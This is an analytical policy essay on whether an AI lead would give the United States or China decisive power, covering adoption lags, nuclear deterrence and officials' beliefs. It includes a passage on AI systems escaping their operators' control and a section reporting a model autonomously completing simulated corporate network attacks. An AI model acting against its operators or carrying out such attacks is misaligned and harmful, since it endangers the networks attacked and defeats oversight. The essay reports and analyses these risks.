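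This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They contrast the Microsoft chief executive's goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science down. If AI makes better predictions from incorrect theories, researchers may hold on to those theories for longer.

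Faster research also shortens only part of a weapons programme. Suppose a programme spends five years on research and design and ten on testing, production and training. If AI makes the research and design ten times as fast, the programme takes 10.5 years instead of 15. Simulation could reduce the testing and robots could speed up production, but the armed forces would first have to trust the simulations, and somebody would have to build the robots. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces can absorb it.

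The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but late. These technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, have uses throughout an economy and need many further inventions to go with them. Ding and Dafoe argue that much of the military effect comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy, and that states with a strong industrial base in the technology gain the most. Their main historical case is electricity, and they expect AI to follow a similar pattern.

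The delay comes from having to reorganize work around a new technology. Pruet and colleagues note that factories first used electricity as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power. The larger gains came later, once owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. On this account, the first country to build AGI might gain less than a rival with more engineers who know how to apply it. Another RAND paper, on productivity, also suggests that AI's economic impact may take time, as that of earlier transformational technologies did.

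AI might break the pattern because it can help with its own adoption. A capable AI system could rewrite old software, plan a new production line and train the staff, none of which an electric motor could do. People have also taken up AI faster than they took up electricity. Pruet and colleagues estimate that about one person in ten worldwide now uses large AI models, little more than three years after the launch of ChatGPT. But individual use is the easy part of adoption, and they judge that AI has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because it isn't capable enough or because people have not found the right ways to use it. Ding and Dafoe's theory is a good guide to AI that remains a tool for human organisations, but a weaker one to AI that could run much of an organisation itself.

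Some military gains, such as better planning, would need little new equipment. Pruet and colleagues explain why a small improvement in planning could have a large effect. They describe a plan's depth as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out. If a trap looks attractive for six decisions and turns out badly at the seventh, a commander needs an AI with a depth of seven to avoid it. Improving from six to seven therefore matters far more in this case than improving from four to five. Real commanders also face missing information, deliberate deception and politicians who overrule them. A contributor to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that AGI would make smarter and faster decisions, but argues that political and military realities would make it less revolutionary than one might expect.

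Military discoveries may also be hard to keep secret. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from secrets about the physical world. A good enough AI system can in principle rediscover the second kind without spying. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but outside researchers came up with the same idea and published it. A follower with strong AI might repeat the leader's discoveries in much less time.

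### Influence, accidents and politics at home

For a state to gain influence over information through AI, people in other countries must use its systems or see what they produce, and then change their views or their governments' policies. AI systems can reach people abroad within a few years, but political loyalties usually take much longer to change. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes the common historical argument that British law, language and ideas spread because of the steam engine. Applied to AI, the argument suggests that the leading country's values would spread with its models. But Britain also used its empire to impose its law and language.

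The most capable model may not have the most users either. If Kahl is right about cheap Chinese systems, China could gain influence over what people abroad read and see even if its models remain months behind. CNAS recommends that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer alternatives that are compatible with democracy and respect other countries' sovereign choices. Respecting those choices limits a supplier's power, because a government that can switch suppliers is harder to control.

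Loss of control would reduce a state's power instead of adding to it. It could happen only if a state gave AI systems access to important networks, money or weapons, and the systems then acted against their operators' intentions on a large scale. The damage could come much faster than any economic gain. It might fall mainly on the leader, whose systems are the most capable and may be the most widely deployed, but it could just as easily hurt both sides. The faster a state tries to turn its lead into power, the less time it has to find out whether its systems are reliable, so the risk of losing control limits the other routes to power.

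Political effects are the hardest to forecast. AI has to change who has work, money or influence before it can change what voters and leaders want, and that will probably take years even if the economic shock is sudden. A country that gets AGI first could then have more potential power but be less able to agree on how to use it. CNAS proposes programmes to soften AGI's effects on society and prevent a loss of cohesion at home and abroad. Forethought sees a similar tension in any attempt to outgrow the rest of the world, because shutting friendly democracies out of trade would conflict with many American values and make Americans poorer in the short term. It thinks a coordinated attempt would be more likely if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government.

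### Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber operations are the most likely exception to the slow conversion of AI into national power, because an attacker needs a model, computing power and network access, but no new factory. Pruet and colleagues give cyber security as an example of "spiky AI", or AI with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, shows how such an ability translates into national power.

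The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, models had to find and exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

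The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, which presumably include a government's military networks.

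Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, but gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme, according to The New Stack's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports in *That Mythos moment* that the UK's AI Security Institute also had early access. So a British government body was testing the most capable American cyber model almost from the start, while most American companies could not use it.

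OpenAI, another American company, matched the result within about five weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates the AI Security Institute's next results to mid-May. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten and also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, but they show that Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could finish The Last Ones.

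The pace surprised the institute too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

How soon a Chinese model reached the same level is uncertain. The institute's April comparison included only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the institute's general estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks holds, a Chinese model would match them between August and November 2026, but this is a projection, not a test result. Kimi K3 scored well in July, but on general benchmarks, which are a poor substitute for a simulated attack.

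The US government is not publicly known to have gained any military or intelligence advantage from Mythos Preview. That is weak evidence that it gained none, since a government that had used the model to spy on a rival would keep that secret. But the government did not own the model, and its relations with the company were poor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* cites a falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 as proof that the United States has no settled balance of power between AI firms and the state. By contrast, it describes China as having a Communist Party firmly in command and a long-standing policy of moving civilian technology quickly into the armed forces. A seven-month American lead could shrink considerably if Washington had to wait several months to use an American company's model, while Beijing could use a Chinese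 company's model at once. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring part of this problem by the time between a government's decision to use a country's computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available.

The recorded reactions abroad were defensive, and none involved a concession to Washington. Stephenson Harwood reports that governments wanted independent verification of what the model could do. Britain had its own institute check the claims, and the institute then urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. It had also published advice with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use AI.

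The case is good evidence that a lead in software can produce a usable capability almost immediately, and that rivals can match it almost as fast. It is weaker evidence about what a determined state could do, because Anthropic chose to share the model with defenders. A state that kept such a model to itself for five weeks might break into many of its rival's networks, and its access could outlast the lead. But it would keep that access only if the rival left the weaknesses unrepaired and failed to notice the intruders, and the rival could use the next model to look for both. The leader would also need enough computing power to attack on a large scale. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process in each attempt, so even in cyber operations a lead in software is more useful to a state that also has more chips.

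## Nuclear retaliation as the limit on any advantage

A state could have the best AI, the most chips and armed forces that know how to use both, and still lose its largest cities to a nuclear-armed rival. Premise 3 is that AI would remove this danger. To do so, it would have to defeat the rival's second-strike capability, which is designed to ensure that the rival can retaliate after any attack.

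### How a weaker state can refuse a stronger one

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons protect a state. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to beat its enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even if it loses every battle.

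North Korea shows that the threat of nuclear retaliation can limit even a very large advantage. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of its own. Yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons programme.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. By the same logic, nuclear weapons are good at protecting a state's survival but do little to protect its lesser interests.

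Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether AI could end this protection in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also try to block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles launched in reply. Missile silos don't move, so the main difficulty in a first strike is finding submarines and the trucks that carry missiles.

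Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon all doubt that AI will make any way of preventing nuclear retaliation reliable enough to act on. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June 2026 that a large AI lead could do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further and expects superintelligence to be able to disarm a nuclear power.

### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. AI might be able to detect submarines that human analysts would miss by combining faint traces from thousands of sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale thinks AI will also make satellites and underwater drones much cheaper, so that a state could afford enough of them to watch whole oceans.

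Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping is increasing the background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI can make better use only of signals that reach a sensor. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only for a while, so drones would have to track it continuously. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones have low endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances.

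The defender can add noise, for instance by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It can also keep its submarines close to home, where its forces can protect them. China's older submarine missile could not reach the continental United States from waters near China. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), the Pentagon estimates that China has now replaced all of these missiles with a longer-range type, which should let its submarines threaten more targets without leaving defended waters. Fearon relays a more extreme suggestion, that states could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

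### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. Finding these trucks is closer to what AI already does well, since it means recognising a known kind of vehicle in a huge number of images. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search.

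But the attacker has to find every launcher, deep inside the rival's territory, and destroy them all at nearly the same time as it destroys the submarines. A launcher that was under a bridge an hour ago may have moved. The rival can also make the search harder very cheaply, and without advanced AI, by using tunnels, decoy trucks and netting over roads. If a state with 100 launchers built 400 decoys that sensors could not tell from the real ones, the attacker would have five times as many targets.

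Pimpale concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but argues that mobile launchers are hard to find only after they leave their bases, and that Russia and China keep theirs there in peacetime. This is a fair point about current practice, but a worried state could change it.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

A state with a perfect missile defence would not need to find its enemy's submarines or launchers, and a partial defence could intercept the missiles that a first strike missed. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale says that missile defence makes an AI-enabled counterforce strike viable. AI could help predict the paths of missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors.

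Today's missile defences are far too weak to block nuclear retaliation. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, so on average they would stop about 24 warheads, and fewer if the attacker used decoys. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a larger American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Interceptors based in space would have to cover the whole planet, because nobody knows where a missile will come from. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that more than 1,600 of them would be needed to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile.

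Pimpale argues that the advantage depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to build more than the other side can stop. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

This example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of "an order of magnitude", or tenfold, by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. If it takes 1,600 interceptors in space to stop one missile, they would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each.

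Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. Research and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of spending in the accounts of the two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from making the hardware more cheaply. Pimpale argues that the price of components also includes a lot of office work, and gives the example of a navigation sensor that can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That makes a larger saving plausible, though not a hundredfold one.

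The defender can build more missiles and decoys, use missiles that change course in flight, or find another way to deliver a warhead. Fearon notes that smugglers get large volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

### Disrupting command networks

An attacker might prevent a state from ordering the use of its nuclear weapons without destroying them. Winter-Levy regards AI-assisted cyberattacks on command networks as the most plausible way for AI to weaken a deterrent, and the hardest to assess, because governments keep the details secret. Claude Mythos Preview's success against simulated company networks is weak evidence of how well AI would perform against nuclear command networks.

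Nuclear command systems are probably among the best protected networks in the world. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network and can work with technology from the 1950s. An intruder would also need to stay inside the system undetected for a long time. A state that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

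Fearon thinks any disruption would be temporary. If so, a cyberattack could only give the attacker time to destroy the weapons by other means. The defender can separate its systems more strictly from outside networks and add more ways to send an order. It can also arrange for retaliation if no order arrives. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation if its leadership was dead.

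### How much certainty an attacker would need

The table shows how many warheads a rival would have left after a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them, which would be an exceptional military success. The stockpile figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) and the deployed figures from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has updated for 2026.

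| | Warheads in stockpile | 5% of stockpile | Deployed warheads | 5% of deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 220 | 1,796 | 90 |
| China | 620 | 31 | 34 | 2 |

These figures are all estimates. US Strategic Command, for example, puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, which would leave 230 warheads instead of 220. If America's 44 interceptors performed as Pimpale says and met no decoys, about seven of the 31 Chinese warheads and about 196 of the 220 Russian ones would get through.

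China's position is much weaker if only deployed warheads count. It stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, and a stored warhead can be used only if a missile survives to carry it. But an average of 5 per cent can also understate the danger to the attacker, because weapons survive in groups. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single submarine that escaped could matter more than everything else the attacker had achieved.

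Whether an attacker would accept such losses is a political question. Many academics think a few surviving warheads are enough to deter anyone, and that attempts to do better are pointless and dangerous. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This disagreement matters more as AI gets better at finding weapons, because AI could make damage limitation much more effective without ever making a splendid first strike possible.

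The attacker would also have to succeed at several tasks at once. Suppose that it has to find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, disrupt the command network and intercept whatever is left, and that each task has an independent 95 per cent chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. That leaves almost one chance in five of a failure that could lead to the destruction of the attacker's cities. To have a 95 per cent chance overall, the attacker would need about a 98.7 per cent chance of success at each task.

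The tasks would not be independent, but however closely the failures are linked, the overall chance of success must be between 80 and 95 per cent. It matters more whether the attacker needs all four tasks to succeed. If it could survive any one failure, for instance because its missile defence could intercept the missiles from one escaped submarine, its chance of success would rise to almost 99 per cent. This is why so much of Pimpale's case depends on missile defence.

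The attacker also could not know that the 95 per cent figure was right. If the true figure for each task were 90 per cent, the overall chance of success would be about 66 per cent. The attacker would need 59 successful trials in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a task succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. It could test an interceptor or practise following submarines for years, but it could not rehearse the full operation against the rival's real forces, because the rehearsal would look like an attack. It could not test its malware on the real command network either. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. A leader who attacked because an AI system reported that it had located every Chinese warhead would be risking the country on the accuracy of that report.

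### Whether the defender has time to adapt

Most of the sceptics' argument depends on countermeasures, which take time. Winter-Levy says the key factor is how fast a state turns AI progress into military advantage compared with how fast its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, a rival's deterrent could be vulnerable for a period.

Rivals have been slow to protect their deterrents before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Pimpale adds that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack, just as it had not during its atomic monopoly. Winter-Levy thinks it never came close to being able to carry out a first strike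 that would prevent nuclear retaliation, so these cases are better evidence that a deterrent can weaken than that a state would exploit the weakness.

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build what it required. He expects its AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. But this cannot happen with a lead as short as today's. If China were seven months behind when the United States began a two-year programme, then for the last 17 months China would have AI at least as good as the United States had at the start. Pimpale's scenario therefore needs either a lead of years or progress so rapid that a lead of a few months is worth years.

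Rapid AI progress would speed up some military capabilities more than others. The Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, would take three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. Other states can also see satellites and interceptors going up, but they might not notice if the leader used better AI to analyse intelligence it was already collecting. A sudden improvement of this kind could make mobile launchers easier to find before their owner knew anything had changed.

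Aschenbrenner's version is faster and relies less on known technology. As Goldstein and Salib report it, superintelligent AI would find a rival's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They think he could be right but are unsure, and they warn against assuming that AI can do anything. Fearon similarly objects that if we credit AI with any ability that physics allows, it could pose any threat and no policy could counter it. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, no AI can predict a submarine's route if the commander chooses it by tossing a coin in private.

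Still, Fearon's countermeasures would not help a state that had no time to build them, but some, such as submarines at sea, are already in place, and others are simple enough to add quickly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect testing, military doctrine and political caution to slow the leading state even if the technology changed overnight, but they accept that a very fast AI takeoff could change their conclusion.

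The answer may also differ between rivals. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI. On this view, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no AI industry, so its position would worsen over the years. The smaller nuclear powers would be the most exposed. Russia could, however, use Chinese AI or open models. Pimpale expects those open models to be several years behind the best models, but they are currently only months behind.

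### Ways around nuclear weapons

A leading state might leave its rival's missiles alone and try to get its way by other means. The most obvious is economic dominance, but North Korea has held out against it. Still, a nuclear power that fell far behind might lose most of its influence on matters other than its own survival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the leader could outlast such a rival, as the United States outlasted the Soviet Union, although that took more than 40 years and Russia kept the missiles.

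Pressure below the nuclear threshold is a more promising way to use an AI lead. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with much better AI could therefore win proxy wars and regional disputes even with every nuclear arsenal intact. It might also make a long series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, until its rival had little left to defend.

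This approach is dangerous because nobody knows where the threshold is. A leader might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor demand, especially after realising where the demands were leading. If each of 20 demands carried an independent 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. A cautious state would probably stop well before it had everything it wanted, leaving it very powerful but without a decisive strategic advantage.

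If AI could covertly persuade a rival's leaders not to resist, a state could gain an advantage without provoking nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on people without AI help, but less well on leaders with their own AI advisers. Fearon thinks AI propaganda is more likely to spread distrust than to persuade a whole society of one view. He adds that if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, that country might have several problems more serious than nuclear weapons.

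### What a state may do if it fears for its deterrent

Even if the sceptics are right that no state will be able to rely on a disarming strike, governments may still fear one and change their nuclear forces in response. A likely example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. Fearon writes that Russian worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to its development, although those defences could stop only a small fraction of Russia's missiles.

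China is also changing its nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda report that it is developing an early-warning system and may have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. The US Department of Defense says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. AI is not known to be the cause of these changes. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises the views of the nuclear expert Tong Zhao, who attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's perceived weakness invited American assertiveness. Fear of American AI would give Beijing another reason to continue the build-up.

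Each way of protecting a deterrent has risks. Moving launchers out of their bases makes them harder to destroy, but exposes them to accidents and may look like preparation for an attack. Giving junior commanders the authority to launch allows a state to retaliate even if its leaders are killed, but means that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission.

Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the report was true. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that AI could leave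 even less time for judgement, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own.

Automated retaliation would remove that judgement. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that would launch a country's weapons unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. An enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders, but a broken communications link could trigger a launch even if no one had attacked.

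There is no public evidence that any state has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda say its main uses in nuclear command systems are thought to be maintenance, training and routine monitoring, though secrecy makes this hard to check. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but governments have not agreed on what this control requires or how to verify it.

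## How leaders in Washington and Beijing read a rival's lead

A government deciding whether to race against a rival's AI programme or attack it can act only on what its leaders believe. Evidence of those beliefs comes from leaders' statements, official documents, surveys of officials and the judgements of outside analysts. Leaders speak and write for an audience, so their speeches and strategies can overstate their beliefs. Officials can answer anonymous surveys more frankly, but presidents don't take part in them. Outside analysts can say what leaders wouldn't admit, but they often have to guess what leaders think.

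### What American leaders and official documents say

Donald Trump says "We are leading China by a lot" in a clip at the start of Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (June 2026). In another clip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

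None of the three says in these clips what would happen to the United States if it lost, or what it could do to China if it won. Trump's "by a lot" is hard to reconcile with a lead of about seven months in model quality, though it would fairly describe the American lead in computing power. Ryan Hass, the podcast's host, says the administration often uses the idea of a race to explain why it wants to increase energy production and limit regulation of AI companies. So the statements are good evidence that Trump's team thinks the race is popular, but weaker evidence of what it thinks the United States would gain by winning.

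The main official US document is the July 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race". Its first line describes a race "to achieve global dominance in AI", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Colin Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that the plan promises the winner "overwhelming economic, military, and geopolitical advantages", which is close to a claim of decisive strategic advantage. The plan's measures are more ordinary and include removing regulations, building infrastructure faster and getting more of the world to use American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar at the time, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Winning in that sense would bring market share and influence, but not a decisive strategic advantage.

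Some of Trump's advisers also doubt that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to expect a lead of a few months to be decisive.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, went much further in November 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission cannot start such a programme, so its recommendation is evidence that the idea had respectable supporters in Washington, but not that a president supported it.

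Joe Biden's officials seem to have come closest to the argument in the four premises. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, American policy circles took up three ideas together: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had interviewed Biden's senior staff wrote that the administration had calculated every move to stop China from winning. This is the reporters' interpretation of background conversations, so it carries less weight than a signed document would, but it fits Biden's restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes to Washington as a whole the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent strategic advantage. That is too general, because it doesn't fit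 Sacks or Krishnan.

### A survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people further down the hierarchy between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of these, 87 per cent serve or have served in the US government. Those with government experience had a median of ten years' service, and almost half of them had worked at the Department of Defense.

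Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 per cent expected it to reduce the risk, and 27 per cent were unsure. Most of the remaining 12 per cent said it would depend on things like how each country uses AI and which one is ahead.

The other answers suggest that the 54 per cent reflects worry about losing control and accidental war more than fear of a decisive advantage. Respondents ranked the danger that AI would speed up operations beyond commanders' control as the top risk of military AI. The erosion of American technological superiority by an adversary's AI came third. Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons, 76 per cent expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability. In their written comments, they feared an accidental nuclear war, for instance after a false warning, more than a deliberate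 attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report no question about whether a rival's lead could threaten the survival of the state, so the survey does not show how many practitioners believe it could.

The respondents expect AGI soon but show little support for racing to it. Their median forecast for AGI-like systems was 2032, with superintelligence following around 2038. Yet only 10 per cent wanted the country to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what a race to AGI would produce. On speed versus safety, 32 per cent leaned towards safety, 29 per cent leaned towards speed, and 38 per cent wanted a balance. A majority (61 per cent) supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

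The respondents may not be typical of American officials. The institute recruited them through professional networks and personal recommendations, and it had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who consider AI an important issue. Even a random sample of 111 would give the 54 per cent figure a margin of error of about nine points. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey doesn't measure opinion in Beijing.

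### A company's advice to Washington

Anthropic published *2028* (2026) in May to shape what American officials believe. It describes two possible worlds in 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and sped up AI adoption in democracies, which then set the rules for the technology. In the other, Washington has done none of this, Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead, and authoritarian governments use the best models for repression on a huge scale.

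Anthropic thinks that prompt action could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If time horizons double every four months, the leader's time horizon would then be 8 to 64 times as long as the follower's, compared with 3.4 times for a seven-month lead. The company bases its optimism on chips, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

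Anthropic's paper makes strong versions of premises 1 and 2. It argues that a lead in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead in AI, and that a government could field a new military capability within "weeks, not years". The second claim is plausible for cyber operations but much less so for anything that needs a factory. The paper also says that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It doesn't claim that a lead would bring world domination, and it describes an ongoing contest, warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

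Anthropic would gain commercially from all three measures it recommends, since Chinese companies compete with it and, by its account, copy its models. The paper is therefore evidence of what an AI company wants officials to think, though its argument could still be right. Anyone who cites it as the American view is mistaking a company's position for the government's, and readers in Beijing could easily do the same.

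### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

In an August 2026 study, CNAS used four ways of interpreting events in China to assess whether, and how far, the country is pursuing AGI. It found that none was enough alone and that the truth was probably "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. CNAS thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

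Xi Jinping's words support the second half of that judgement. In April 2025 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. The central message on state television was that China should rely on itself and "maintain an application-oriented approach". The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* takes this to mean that China's race is to use AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible.

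China's official documents also put little emphasis on AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI also sounds less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

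A government would presumably leave a secret AGI project out of its published plans. But a project that large would need an enormous amount of computing power in one place, and Transformer says the government has made no concerted effort to gather it.

Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan (2026) explains in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they want to use AI in manufacturing, medicine, education and government. He later told the Brookings podcast that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Spending plans are consistent with his account. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

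However, spending depends on means as well as aims. Chinese companies have less capital than American ones, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Chan himself partly attributes China's focus on cheap models and wide adoption to these constraints. If they eased, Beijing might become more interested in AGI.

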